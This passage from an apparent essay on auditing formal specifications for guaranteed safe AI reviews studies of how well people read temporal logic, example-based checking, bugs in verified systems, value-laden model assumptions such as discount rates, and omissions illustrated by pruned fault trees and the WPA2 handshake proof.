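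One quoted formula, which an algorithm learned from data, covers two cases. If *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then another quantity must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, *y* must be below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. A reader can decode all of this and still not know whether 1.69 is the right threshold.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each judged 30 specifications for a blue team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never moved. Participants could answer that a specification was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), that some plan could satisfy it and still lose, or that no plan could satisfy it. They received instructions, practice questions with feedback,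 and payment for each correct answer.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which can attach time limits to statements. Here is an invented one of the same kind, for a robot that starts at home:

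*F[0,10] flag ∧ F[0,20] home ∧ G[0,20] ¬red*

*F* means "at some point in this period", *G* means "throughout this period", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". It seems to describe a winning plan: reach the flag within 10 steps, be home within 20, and never touch a red robot. But the robot is already home at step 0, which satisfies the second condition. It can therefore walk to the flag, stay there and never bring it back. The corrected version puts one condition inside the other:

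*F[0,10] (flag ∧ F[0,10] home) ∧ G[0,20] ¬red*

Now the robot has to be home within 10 steps *after* reaching the flag. A reader who only checks that a sensible plan satisfies the first formula will miss the flaw. To find it, she has to look for a bad plan that also satisfies that formula.

In the study by Siu and colleagues, participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, and this tendency was even stronger. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they had found one winning plan. Accepting a bad specification is the worse mistake for an auditor because the verifier will then certify bad outputs, whereas a good specification that she rejects has to be checked again.

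Participants were only about 0.09 standard deviations more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, so confidence was almost no guide to correctness. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. They scored higher on average, but the rank correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28, and their scores varied a lot.

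Participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Most preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. Length and depth of nesting had no significant effect either, though participants tended to make slightly more mistakes on the more complex specifications. The specifications ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols, so the experiment doesn't show that people read long specifications as well as short ones.

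Siu and colleagues don't claim that the 45% carries over to real audits. The task was new to all the participants, and a wrong answer lost them only the bonus. They also had to work by reading alone, while a professional auditor would probably have software to search for a losing plan.

### What an approval is worth

The tendency to accept specifications matters more than the average score, because it determines how much anyone can learn from an approval. By Bayes' rule,

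*odds of a bad specification after approval = odds before × P(approve | bad) / P(approve | good)*

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of specifications are bad, and that a reader approves 80% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. Her approval lowers the chance that a specification is bad only from 10% to 8.9%. If she approved only 10% of the bad ones, it would lower the chance to 1.4%. As with bad schedules, the operator can estimate how many flaws the reader misses by planting some.

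### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make in linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler notation without numerical time limits. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither he nor the audience noticed.

They surveyed students on a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Participants translated formulas into English, which is close to what an auditor does, and English sentences into formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later surveyed more groups for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. One group consisted mainly of people at a symposium, attended by leading researchers, on a version of LTL for finite sequences of events.

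| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 20% | 34% |
| 31 engineering students, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group found reading easier than writing, which favors the model audit, since auditors mostly read. Error rates of 15% to 20% among experts are still high for formulas this short, and a specification may contain dozens of them.

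One common mistake was to read "always" into a formula that doesn't contain it. Suppose the specification for the example grid includes this rule:

*line out → next hour, load below 700 MW*

In LTL, a formula without "always" in front applies only to the first moment. The rule therefore covers only an outage in the first hour of the day, so a schedule that overloads the remaining line at 5 pm still satisfies it. The researchers made five reading errors that involved adding or ignoring an "always", and four of them came from a single formula of this type. Adding an "always" is a dangerous mistake for an auditor because it leads her to believe in a guarantee that doesn't exist.

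People also misread "until". The formula *plant on U line repaired* means that the line will be repaired at some point and that the plant stays on until then. Some people wrongly think it also requires the plant to switch off after the repair. Others overlook that it requires the repair to happen, and about half of the 57 students and two of the researchers made this mistake. If the formula is one of the model's assumptions, a reader who makes this mistake won't notice that every certificate depends on the line being repaired.

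Earlier studies found similar problems with Z, a notation that describes software using sets and logic. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and his co-authors found that computer scientists trained in Z often read it as they would ordinary language. For example, they treated a case as relevant to a rule because the two shared the same words, even if the rule didn't apply. When a specification referred to real things, they reasoned informally about those things instead of following the logic. This is worrying for world models, where nearly every variable refers to something real. An engineer who reads "demand" may rely on what she knows about demand and miss how the equation uses the variable.

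A 2014 study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer was more encouraging. Students on a course about specification and verification interpreted Z correctly 89% of the time when they had to recognize symbols, 79% for logical implications, and 63% for operations that the specification had left incomplete. An auditor is much more likely to need to interpret implications and incomplete operations than to recognize symbols.

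### Experts and training

Some people do much better. Greenman and colleagues found that one year's students on a British course about self-programming agents, which covered LTL in depth, got 8% of the LTL questions wrong after a lecture. American students on an embedded systems course answered nearly the same questions after a lecture, and got 39% of the reading questions and 63% of the writing questions wrong. The British students had chosen a specialized course, so they may have been stronger to begin with.

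Vinter's team found that years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than type of training did. Short courses helped people read Z but not interpret it correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest, though their experiment didn't test this, that the usual training may be the wrong kind for checking specifications. Specialists in formal methods practice building rules and seldom check them by hand, so they might learn more from auditors and quality inspectors, whose work is to find ways of breaking rules.

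Targeted practice might also help. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tutor in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. If a learner keeps choosing answers that fit the wrong reading of "until", the tutor explains that operator and adjusts the next questions. A company could give its auditors a test like this before letting them sign off on a specification.

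Better notation may also help, although the three formats made no difference in capture the flag. In the first LTL surveys, some students misunderstood an operator called "after", which refers to the very next state. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state", and judging by their data, this seems to have helped.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

The best evidence in favor of the model audit comes from a method in which people hardly read the formulas. In a 2026 paper, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested this method on regular expressions, which are compact patterns that describe sets of text strings, such as all valid dates.

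The participants were three groups of 50 people with programming experience. Each problem had a description in English and four candidate patterns. The first group read the patterns and picked one, or answered that none was right or that they were unsure. The other two groups judged examples, such as whether a particular string was a valid date, and one of these groups could also see the patterns. A program called PICK chose examples on which the patterns gave different results, and eliminated any pattern that conflicted with two of a participant's judgments.

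| Problem | Read the patterns | Judged examples, patterns shown | Judged examples, patterns hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words made of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct pattern) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The date problem is the closest to an audit, because all four patterns were wrong. Only 26% of the people who read the patterns realized this, while 38% chose one that gets the lengths of the months backwards, so it rejects 31 January and accepts 31 April. Most people would immediately say that 31 April isn't a date if asked, but the error is easy to miss in a long line of brackets and digits. Even among the thirteen readers who said they regularly used regular expressions, nobody solved both this problem and the one about a's and b's.

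The method didn't always help. The gain for variable names was small enough to be due to chance, and for times of day only the group that couldn't see the patterns did significantly better than the readers. The 70% for dates may also be inflated, because participants solved that problem by eliminating all four patterns, and a few careless judgments can produce the same result.

Prasad and colleagues also report a significant improvement for access-control policies, which are rules about who may use what. For LTL, people with almost no knowledge of the notation did as well by judging examples as trained people had done in the earlier surveys. Those judging examples needed a median of only eight judgments for a problem with three candidate formulas and 13 for one with nine.

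This is a small decision audit inside a model audit, much like asking operators to read 50 schedules chosen to expose flaws. People judge concrete cases, which they are good at, and the formal notation lets a computer find the cases worth asking about. Random cases would be much less useful. If someone tested the faulty date pattern on ten random real dates, there would be only about an 18% chance that it would wrongly reject at least one.

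It is unclear how widely the method applies. The computer has to find where two candidates differ, which is possible for regular expressions and LTL but may not be for a model with probabilities and continuous power flows. Each example also has to be easy to judge, and judging a grid schedule may take half an hour. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often label examples incorrectly, and has them choose between descriptions of a program's overall behavior instead. If every candidate leaves out the same variable, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

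The verifier can also check examples directly. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a specification alone implies the expected answer. One AI-written specification was for a program that finds a number in a list and returns its position, or −1 if the number isn't there. The program was correct, and the verifier confirmed that it met the specification, but the tests showed that the specification would also have allowed an answer of −2. To find specifications that demand too much, the researchers added statements that ought to fail and checked that they did. For the grid, an engineer could write ten schedules that must pass and ten that must not. They would cover only the problems she had thought of, but she could rerun them after every change without rereading the model.

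### Ratings and detection rates

Many user studies of specifications measure whether people like them, not whether people can find the errors in them. In *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 students trained in a specification language for C programs rated 70 pairs of code and specification. They scored each specification from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them understand the program and how well it captured the intended behavior. Some specifications were the researchers' own reference versions and the rest came from four AI-based tools, but the students didn't know which were which.

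On the second question, the new tool SpecSyn scored 4.07, the older tool SpecGen scored 3.92, and the reference specifications scored 3.95. None of these differences was statistically significant. Ma and colleagues also measured quality with a verifier on a benchmark of 50 programs. Using GPT-5, SpecGen produced specifications that covered only 60% of what the reference specifications contained, and 17% of their statements were incorrect. The corresponding figures for SpecSyn were 76% and 3%.

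So specifications from a tool that often leaves things out can look as good to trained readers as the reference specifications. However, the students saw only 14 functions, chosen so that every tool had produced something for them, and SpecGen may have done unusually well on those. The students did notice when specifications were nearly empty, giving low marks to the two tools that covered least, but a single missing condition is much harder to notice.

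Earlier studies also don't show how many planted errors readers would find. In *SpecGen* (2024), 15 doctoral students rated the tool's specifications 4.54 out of 5 on average and correct ones 4.83. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), people read AI-written specifications based on food-safety law. They rated the specification mostly or fully complete in 94% of 120 ratings and judged only three specifications implausible. The specifications in both studies may well have been good, but people who tend to approve what they read would also give flawed ones high ratings.

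Faria and colleagues gave seven master's students a series of verification tasks that involved writing specifications that pass a verifier. The students completed 86% of the tasks with an AI assistant and 42% by hand. That is a large gain, but the study didn't measure auditing, because the students weren't looking for errors in someone else's work.

### Both audits on the same task

None of these studies had one group audit a model while another audited decisions made in the same system. PICK comes closest, since some people read patterns and others judged cases to solve the same problem. But a computer used the patterns to choose the cases, so the result doesn't show how well people would have done with a random sample. PICK also doesn't report how long people took, because they may have been doing other things at the same time. Without those times, we can't tell which method finds more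 errors per hour.

The formulas also had fewer than 50 symbols, which is tiny compared with the 4,600 lines of definitions behind the xv6 proof. People worked alone, usually for an hour or two at most, while a real audit might involve a team working for months with a verifier available. The studies tested specifications written in logic or code, but much of a grid model consists of physical equations. Power engineers read those equations every day and may be much better at reading them than programmers are at reading temporal logic.

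In a fair test, researchers would plant flaws in one simulated grid and give two groups of engineers the same number of hours to find them. One group would get the model and specification, and the other would get a random sample of schedules with the resulting line flows. Some flaws should favor the first group, such as a missing "always" that matters only in a rare double failure, and others should favor the second, such as a maintenance crew that the model leaves out. The researchers would count the flaws each group found, the false alarms it raised, and how often it was confident and wrong. A third group would judge schedules that a computer had picked using the model, to show whether the advantage of examples holds outside regular expressions.

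## Modeling assumptions as the place where judgment remains

Engineers could find every planted flaw in a grid model and still disagree about whether to use it. One might accept that two power lines fail independently while another considers this reckless, even if both understand the equations. Independence is a modeling assumption, a choice that the model's mathematics doesn't justify.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI can turn this into an argument:

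1. A certificate is worth no more than the assumptions behind it.
2. The mathematics of the model doesn't justify those assumptions.
3. Judging them takes the same knowledge and values as judging the AI system's decisions.
4. Auditing the model therefore reproduces the original problem.

The first two claims are close to right. The argument turns on the third, which is true of some assumptions and false of others.

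### The choices inside a model

Anyone who models the example grid has to make at least seven kinds of choice.

| Choice | In the grid model | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System boundary | Whether to include the neighboring town's lines | Engineering evidence, and a view on whether the town's blackouts count |
| Level of detail | One demand figure for the city or one per street | Comparing the results of both versions |
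| Probability distributions | How often demand exceeds the forecast by more than 20% | Data for ordinary days, mostly expert judgment for rare ones |
| Independence | Whether one cause can bring down two lines | Failure records and inspections |
| Time horizon | Whether to count damage that shortens a transformer's life by years | Engineering evidence, and a view on how much later costs matter |
| Acceptable risk | One overload day in 10,000 | Values, and what people will pay |
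| Formal stand-in for a vague term | "No line overloads" in place of "nobody comes to harm" | Values, with examples to expose a bad fit |

Evidence can nearly settle some modeling assumptions, such as how much detail a model can leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can make a specification easier to express and verify, but may make the predictions less accurate. A modeler can measure the loss of accuracy by comparing the predictions of a coarse version with those of a detailed one.

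Drawing the system boundary involves a value judgment, though it looks just as technical. Suppose the AI system relieves the city's lines by sending power through the neighboring town. If the model stops at the city limits, it leaves out any overload in the town. An engineer can calculate how much power will flow through the town, but she can't determine from her engineering expertise whether the city may impose that risk on it.

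Vague terms are even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people sometimes disagree about whether someone has been harmed. A two-hour power cut is a nuisance for most households but an emergency for someone on a home ventilator. The grid's specification covers only overloads, not harm, so a schedule that cuts off a whole suburb can pass.

Some of the paper's alternatives bring human judgment back. One is to write the specification in logic but use a trained neural network to classify which situations count as harm. The judgment then depends on the network's training, which auditors can't read. Another is to define harm by how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge the outcome. In the paper's ranking of specifications, the lowest level above no specification is a pool of human judges who evaluate the system's safety, which is much the same as a decision audit.

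A specification for the whole system can avoid some of these definitions. A carmaker can require that a self-driving car never hits a pedestrian without defining what it means for the car's camera software to recognize one correctly. The grid operator likewise doesn't need to define a good demand forecast.

### Two lines in a storm

Suppose each of the city's two lines has a 1% chance of failing during a severe storm. If the failures are independent, the chance that both lines fail is

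*0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001*

Now suppose that 10% of each line's failures have a cause that brings down both, such as the collapse of a tower that carries them. The shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each line then has a 0.009 chance of failing from a separate cause, and the chance that both do is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total probability of losing both lines is about 0.0011.

Changing one line of the model changes the answer by a factor of eleven. Each power line fails in 1% of storms in both versions, so the failure rates of individual power lines don't show which version is right. A proof doesn't either, because the verifier can prove theorems about both.

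The difference can determine whether a schedule passes. If the specification allows a double failure in at most one storm in 2,000, the operator can rely on the two lines when the model treats their failures as independent, but not when it assumes that 10% of failures have shared causes. The result changes when that share is about 4%.

Settling this with data would take a long time. At the specification's limit, the second line fails in 5% of the storms that bring down the first. By the 3/*n* rule for samples with no failures, ruling out a rate that high takes about 60 storms that bring down the first line, with the second surviving every one. Since the first line fails in one storm in 100, the operator would have to wait for about 6,000 storms. She could pool the records of 100 similar pairs of lines and wait for only 60 storms, but someone would have to judge whether the pairs are similar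 enough.

An engineer can learn more about whether both lines are likely to fail together by following the route and checking whether they share towers or control equipment. She would want the same knowledge to judge a schedule on a stormy night, which supports the critics. But the modeler needs it only once, with an update when somebody moves a line, while a reviewer needs it for every stormy hour. The reviewer would also have to use it to estimate the probability that both lines fail, which few people could do by looking at a schedule.

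The modeler can also drop the assumption. Two lines can't both fail more often than one of them does, so the chance of a double failure is at most 0.01, however the failures are related. This bound requires no judgment about towers, but it is 100 times the figure for independent failures, so the operator might have to run expensive local power stations through every storm. Somebody still has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the price.

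### False assumptions in verified software

There is direct evidence from software of what happens when a valid proof rests on false assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together and can often continue if one fails. The researchers read the code and tested it under difficult conditions, such as duplicated messages and simulated disk errors.

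They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. If the underlying prover crashed, one of the tool bugs could make IronFleet's build program report that even plainly wrong code had passed.

None of the bugs were in the protocols, the intricate rules that keep the computers in agreement, although the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Of 555 bugs they sampled from one year of reports on four unverified systems, 12 were protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

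The faulty assumptions were at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using a method that can lose them or deliver them twice. After a duplicate update, a user could see the reply to a message but not the message itself. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network has the properties they stated, but users could still see the wrong data.

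Verdi's recovery code had a similar problem. It erased the old backup of its data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps would lose both.

Even specialists can disagree about what a technical term means. IronFleet's developers set out to prove "linearizability", which roughly means that many computers behave like a single one. Fonseca and colleagues expected this to include carrying out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. They disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicates by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and that their understanding of linearizability didn't include the exactly-once property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Agreeing on a formal definition of "harm" will be much harder than agreeing on a technical term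 like this one.

These cases largely confirm that a certificate is worth no more than its assumptions, but a false assumption doesn't always cause a failure. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component fails only if its developers make a mistake in the code *and* a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. For example, IronFleet's specification allowed duplicates, but its code removed them. Similarly, a false assumption in the grid model matters only when the AI system proposes a schedule that depends on it, though a strong scheduler may well propose one.

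Even if mathematics can't justify assumptions, it can expose bad ones. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the counter could reach any value after a single operation. This showed that the specification allowed something nobody wanted. They also built a tool that deliberately damages a program to check whether the verifier rejects it. A grid engineer could try this by deleting the scheduler's rule about spare capacity and checking that the verifier starts to reject schedules.

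The location of the bugs is somewhat encouraging for auditors, because the interface code was usually only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs relied on. The researchers' testing toolkit concentrated on such code and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. One of the three it missed involved a kind of memory use that the proofs didn't consider at all, and testers are less likely to check an assumption that nobody has written down.

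### A value judgment in the form of a number

Many economic models of climate change contain a number for how much the welfare of future people should count. No measurement can show what that number should be, whereas a lost message can show that an assumption about a network is false.

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, called for urgent, sharp cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced this conclusion mainly to the rate at which the Review discounts future welfare, which is 0.1% a year. His own model, DICE, starts at 3% and declines to about 1% over 300 years. A loss of welfare 100 years from now counts about 90% as much as the same loss today if the rate is 0.1%, but only about 5% as much at a constant 3%.

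When Nordhaus put the Stern Review's discount rate into DICE, his model of the climate and economy, and changed nothing else, the optimal carbon price for 2005 rose from about $17 to $159 per ton of carbon.

| Calculation | Discount rate on welfare | Curvature | Carbon price for 2005, per ton of carbon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICE, standard version | 3%, declining slowly | 1 | $17.12 |
| DICE with the Review's rate | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
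| DICE with the Review's rate, recalibrated | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |
| The Review's own estimate, from another model | 0.1% | 1 | $311 |

Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Future people will probably be richer than we are, so a higher curvature gives their losses less weight. In the simplest version of the theory, with a constant population,

*interest rate = discount rate on welfare + curvature × economic growth per person*

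Nordhaus argues that a modeler who wants to match real interest rates and savings can't choose the discount rate and the curvature separately. If the interest rate is 5% and growth is 2%, for example, a curvature of 1 requires a discount rate of 3%, and a discount rate of zero requires a curvature of 2.5. With the Stern Review's discount rate of 0.1%, curvature of 1 and projected growth of 1.3%, the formula gives an interest rate of only 1.4%. When Nordhaus kept the 0.1% but raised the curvature to fit the economic data, the carbon price fell back nearly to its original level.

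The disagreement is partly ethical, although this makes it look factual. It includes whether today's markets should determine how much later generations count, when people who aren't born yet don't trade in them. Nordhaus himself lists other ethical positions, such as requiring each generation to leave behind at least as much capital as it inherited, or making the poorest generation as well off as possible.

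The episode is good evidence that explicit assumptions help. Nordhaus, an outside critic, found a decisive number and measured its effect in a paper dated 17 November 2006, within weeks of the Review's launch. But he was a leading expert in the field and had built his own model, DICE. Even he couldn't identify why the Review's carbon price was still about twice what DICE produced with the same discount rate, and he wrote that outsiders would find it virtually impossible to understand the Review's detailed results.

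Finding the discount rate also didn't end the argument. According to the encyclopedia article *Stern Review*, the review's defenders replied that it was right to make risk and ethics "central and explicit". Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was skeptical of the very low rate, but thought economists were much less sure about the right one than they assumed. Dietz and Stern (2014) kept a high discount rate in DICE but changed its assumptions about growth, damage and climate risk. They still got a recommendation for strong emissions controls, so the discount rate wasn't the only choice that mattered.

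In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) have since revised DICE's discount rates, along with much else in the model. They report a major increase in the estimated damage from each additional ton of emissions. In slides that cite their work, Hogan attributes most of the remaining differences between such estimates to discount rates and says the debate continues.

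Nordhaus's method of criticism is also a problem for anyone who hopes to judge assumptions instead of decisions. He imagines a flaw in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onward. He calculates that the Review's assumptions would justify spending about $7 trillion today, or 15% of a year's world consumption, to prevent it. He calls this absurd and counts it against the discount rate. So he judges a general assumption by a particular decision that follows from it. He also quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who warned against choosing a discount rate before knowing what the alternatives imply.

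The same probably applies to the grid's limit of one overload day in 10,000. People may not know whether they accept it until they see what it costs and which neighborhoods lose power. They would be judging decisions again, but a few revealing examples might be enough.

### What stating the assumptions achieves

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs that could be false. They also point to other safety-critical industries, where developers have to state every assumption they need to show that a system meets the required level of risk. Regulators and the public can then challenge any they find unacceptable. Ammann, a contributor to the paper, similarly argues that guaranteed safe AI doesn't clearly need more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones.

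A reviewer who approves a schedule before a storm has also assumed something about double failures, perhaps without noticing, and another reviewer may assume something different the next day. People can test or dispute an assumption only if it is stated. Even then, expert researchers needed months to find the bugs in the verified systems, so publishing a model helps mostly where somebody has the skill and a reason to examine it.

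Writing assumptions down also lets people act without settling every disagreement. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows several world models and specifications at once. If one engineer believes that lines fail independently and another believes that 10% of failures have a shared cause, the operator can check each schedule under both assumptions. If a schedule passes under both, the engineers don't need to agree on which is right. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that parties with little trust in each other could coordinate this way, as countries do in nuclear treaties when they can verify each other's compliance. The parties would still have to agree on which models to include.

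People can also settle general assumptions before they face pressure to decide a particular case. At 5 pm in a storm, a reviewer who rejects the cheap schedule may have to order an expensive power station to start, so she will be tempted to decide that both lines will probably hold. If engineers set the share of common-cause failures the previous spring, she can't adjust it to justify the cheap schedule. The engineers also didn't know whose power would be at stake that night, which should have made it easier to discuss the number on its merits.

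They did know who would gain on average, though. The owner of a local power station earns more if the model assumes many double failures. The pressure can also return in December, when the verifier has rejected several schedules in a row and somebody proposes a lower figure. That person at least has to change a document that other people can read.

The history of bridges suggests that general theory can do better than case-by-case judgment. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections may well explain part of the improvement. But engineers can test an assumption about the strength of steel thousands of times and then use it in every bridge, which they can't do with an opinion about one bridge.

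### How much judgment is left

The verifier computes what the assumptions imply. In a grid with 1,000 lines, 499,500 pairs of lines could fail together, and no reviewer could work out the resulting flows for even one schedule. People auditing the model don't have to do this work, so the critics are wrong to say that the audit reproduces the whole problem.

The judgments about common causes and acceptable risk remain, but they move from the hourly schedules to the model, where they are easier to see and different people can make each one. Engineers can investigate the towers, and the people who would lose power can have a say in the limit on overloads.

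Formal models also require judgments that nobody had to make before. A reviewer can reject a schedule because the storm worries her, without naming a probability. The modeler has to enter a figure for the share of failures with a common cause, such as 0%, 4% or 10%, even if she has no good basis for choosing one. A range from 0% to 10% would help, as the band around demand does, but she would then have to judge whether 10% is high enough.

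How much effort the audit saves therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the assumptions. For aircraft collision avoidance, a page of assumptions had consequences at hundreds of billions of points. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust version of this specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts. By the time people had written down those facts and agreed on what "harmful" means, they would already have made most of the judgments needed to assess the advice.

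## What inspection cannot see: omitted variables and missing mechanisms

An engineer who thinks 10% is the wrong share for common-cause failures can find the number in the grid model and check it against inspections or failure records. The model omits the maintenance crews, so it has no entry about them for her to check. It may have consistent units, a source for every number and a valid proof, and still lack something that overloads lines.

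The auditor can find an omission only by comparing the model with what she knows about the grid. Psychologists tested how well people do this with a much simpler system, a car that won't start.

### The pruned fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and each cause into more specific ones. Engineers use them to estimate how often a complex system will fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one with six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh covered "all other problems".

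Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. All of them imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

A student who noticed that a branch was missing should have added its share to "all other problems". The correct figure for a pruned tree is therefore the share that people with the full tree gave to the removed branches and "all other" combined. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the averages, including those for a group of professional mechanics:

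| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other" | Correct share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students should have moved 39 percentage points into "all other" but moved only six. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The 26 students did slightly better, but their tree omitted the battery, which people with the full tree considered the most common cause.

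The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since they moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. But the mechanics still failed to move more than half of it, and the groups were too small for a precise comparison.

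A second study gave the same result and also found that people shown a pruned tree thought starting failures were less likely overall. Leaving causes out of a model could similarly make the whole system look safer to its auditors.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but splitting one cause into two branches made it seem more important. An auditor who reads a grid model with three modules on weather and one on staff may similarly worry too much about weather.

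Later researchers took the effect as established and looked for its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The second is ambiguity, since people might count a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as an ignition fault under "battery". The third is credibility, since people might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If credibility is part of the problem, an auditor should list the causes herself before opening the developer's model.

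The experiments may exaggerate how badly a real audit would go. The participants were dividing up percentages and had not been asked to search for missing branches. An auditor with a week and instructions to find omissions would probably notice that the car's battery was missing. But a power grid has far more parts than a car, and some of them are much less familiar.

### How a missing variable distorts the others

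An omission can also make the remaining entries wrong. Suppose a line must stay below 90 °C, and its temperature depends on the load it carries and on the air around it:

*line temperature = a + β · load + γ · air temperature*

A modeler who leaves out air temperature will fit a line to load alone. In the records, air temperature may itself change with load, by an average of δ for each extra unit. Replacing air temperature in the equation with *c* + δ · load, where *c* is a constant, and collecting the terms gives an estimated effect of load of

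*β + γδ*

The estimate is right only if air temperature doesn't matter (γ = 0) or doesn't vary with load in the records (δ = 0).

In this invented case, every 100 MW of load heats the line by 10 °C, and every 1 °C rise in air temperature heats it by 1 °C. People use more electricity on cold evenings, so in the records the air is 6 °C colder for each extra 100 MW of load. A modeler who leaves out air temperature will therefore estimate that 100 MW heats the line by 10 − 6 = 4 °C.

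| Situation | Load | Air | Actual line temperature | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter evening, in the records | 600 MW | 0 °C | 60 °C | 60 °C |
| Mild evening, in the records | 300 MW | 18 °C | 48 °C | 48 °C |
| Hot afternoon, batteries charging | 600 MW | 35 °C | 95 °C | 60 °C |

The model fits the records perfectly but fails when the AI system does something new. A scheduler set up to use cheap electricity might well charge batteries on hot afternoons, when solar power is plentiful, and the verifier would certify the schedule with a 30-degree margin.

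More records of the same kind would only make the modeler more certain of the 4 °C. The operator could break the link between load and weather by varying the load at random, but only as far as customers and safety allow. A modeler who starts from the physics of heat has a better chance of catching the omission, because the standard equations include the surrounding air.

### A proved handshake with a missing step

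A model can also leave out a whole step in a process. Most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s used a security standard called WPA2. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called the four-way handshake, to confirm that both devices know the password and to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a formal proof that the key stays secret and that neither device is talking to an impostor.

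In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could make a Wi-Fi device reinstall a key it was already using. The encryption depends on a counter that must never repeat under the same key, and reinstalling the key reset the counter. The attacker could then decrypt some traffic and, with some versions of the encryption, forge it. Most devices of the time were vulnerable in some form until their manufacturers released updates.

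The attack didn't contradict what He and colleagues had proved. As Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out, the attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate either device during the handshake. But the model used in the proof covered how two devices agree on a key and didn't define when a device installs it, so the proof didn't rule out installing the same key twice.

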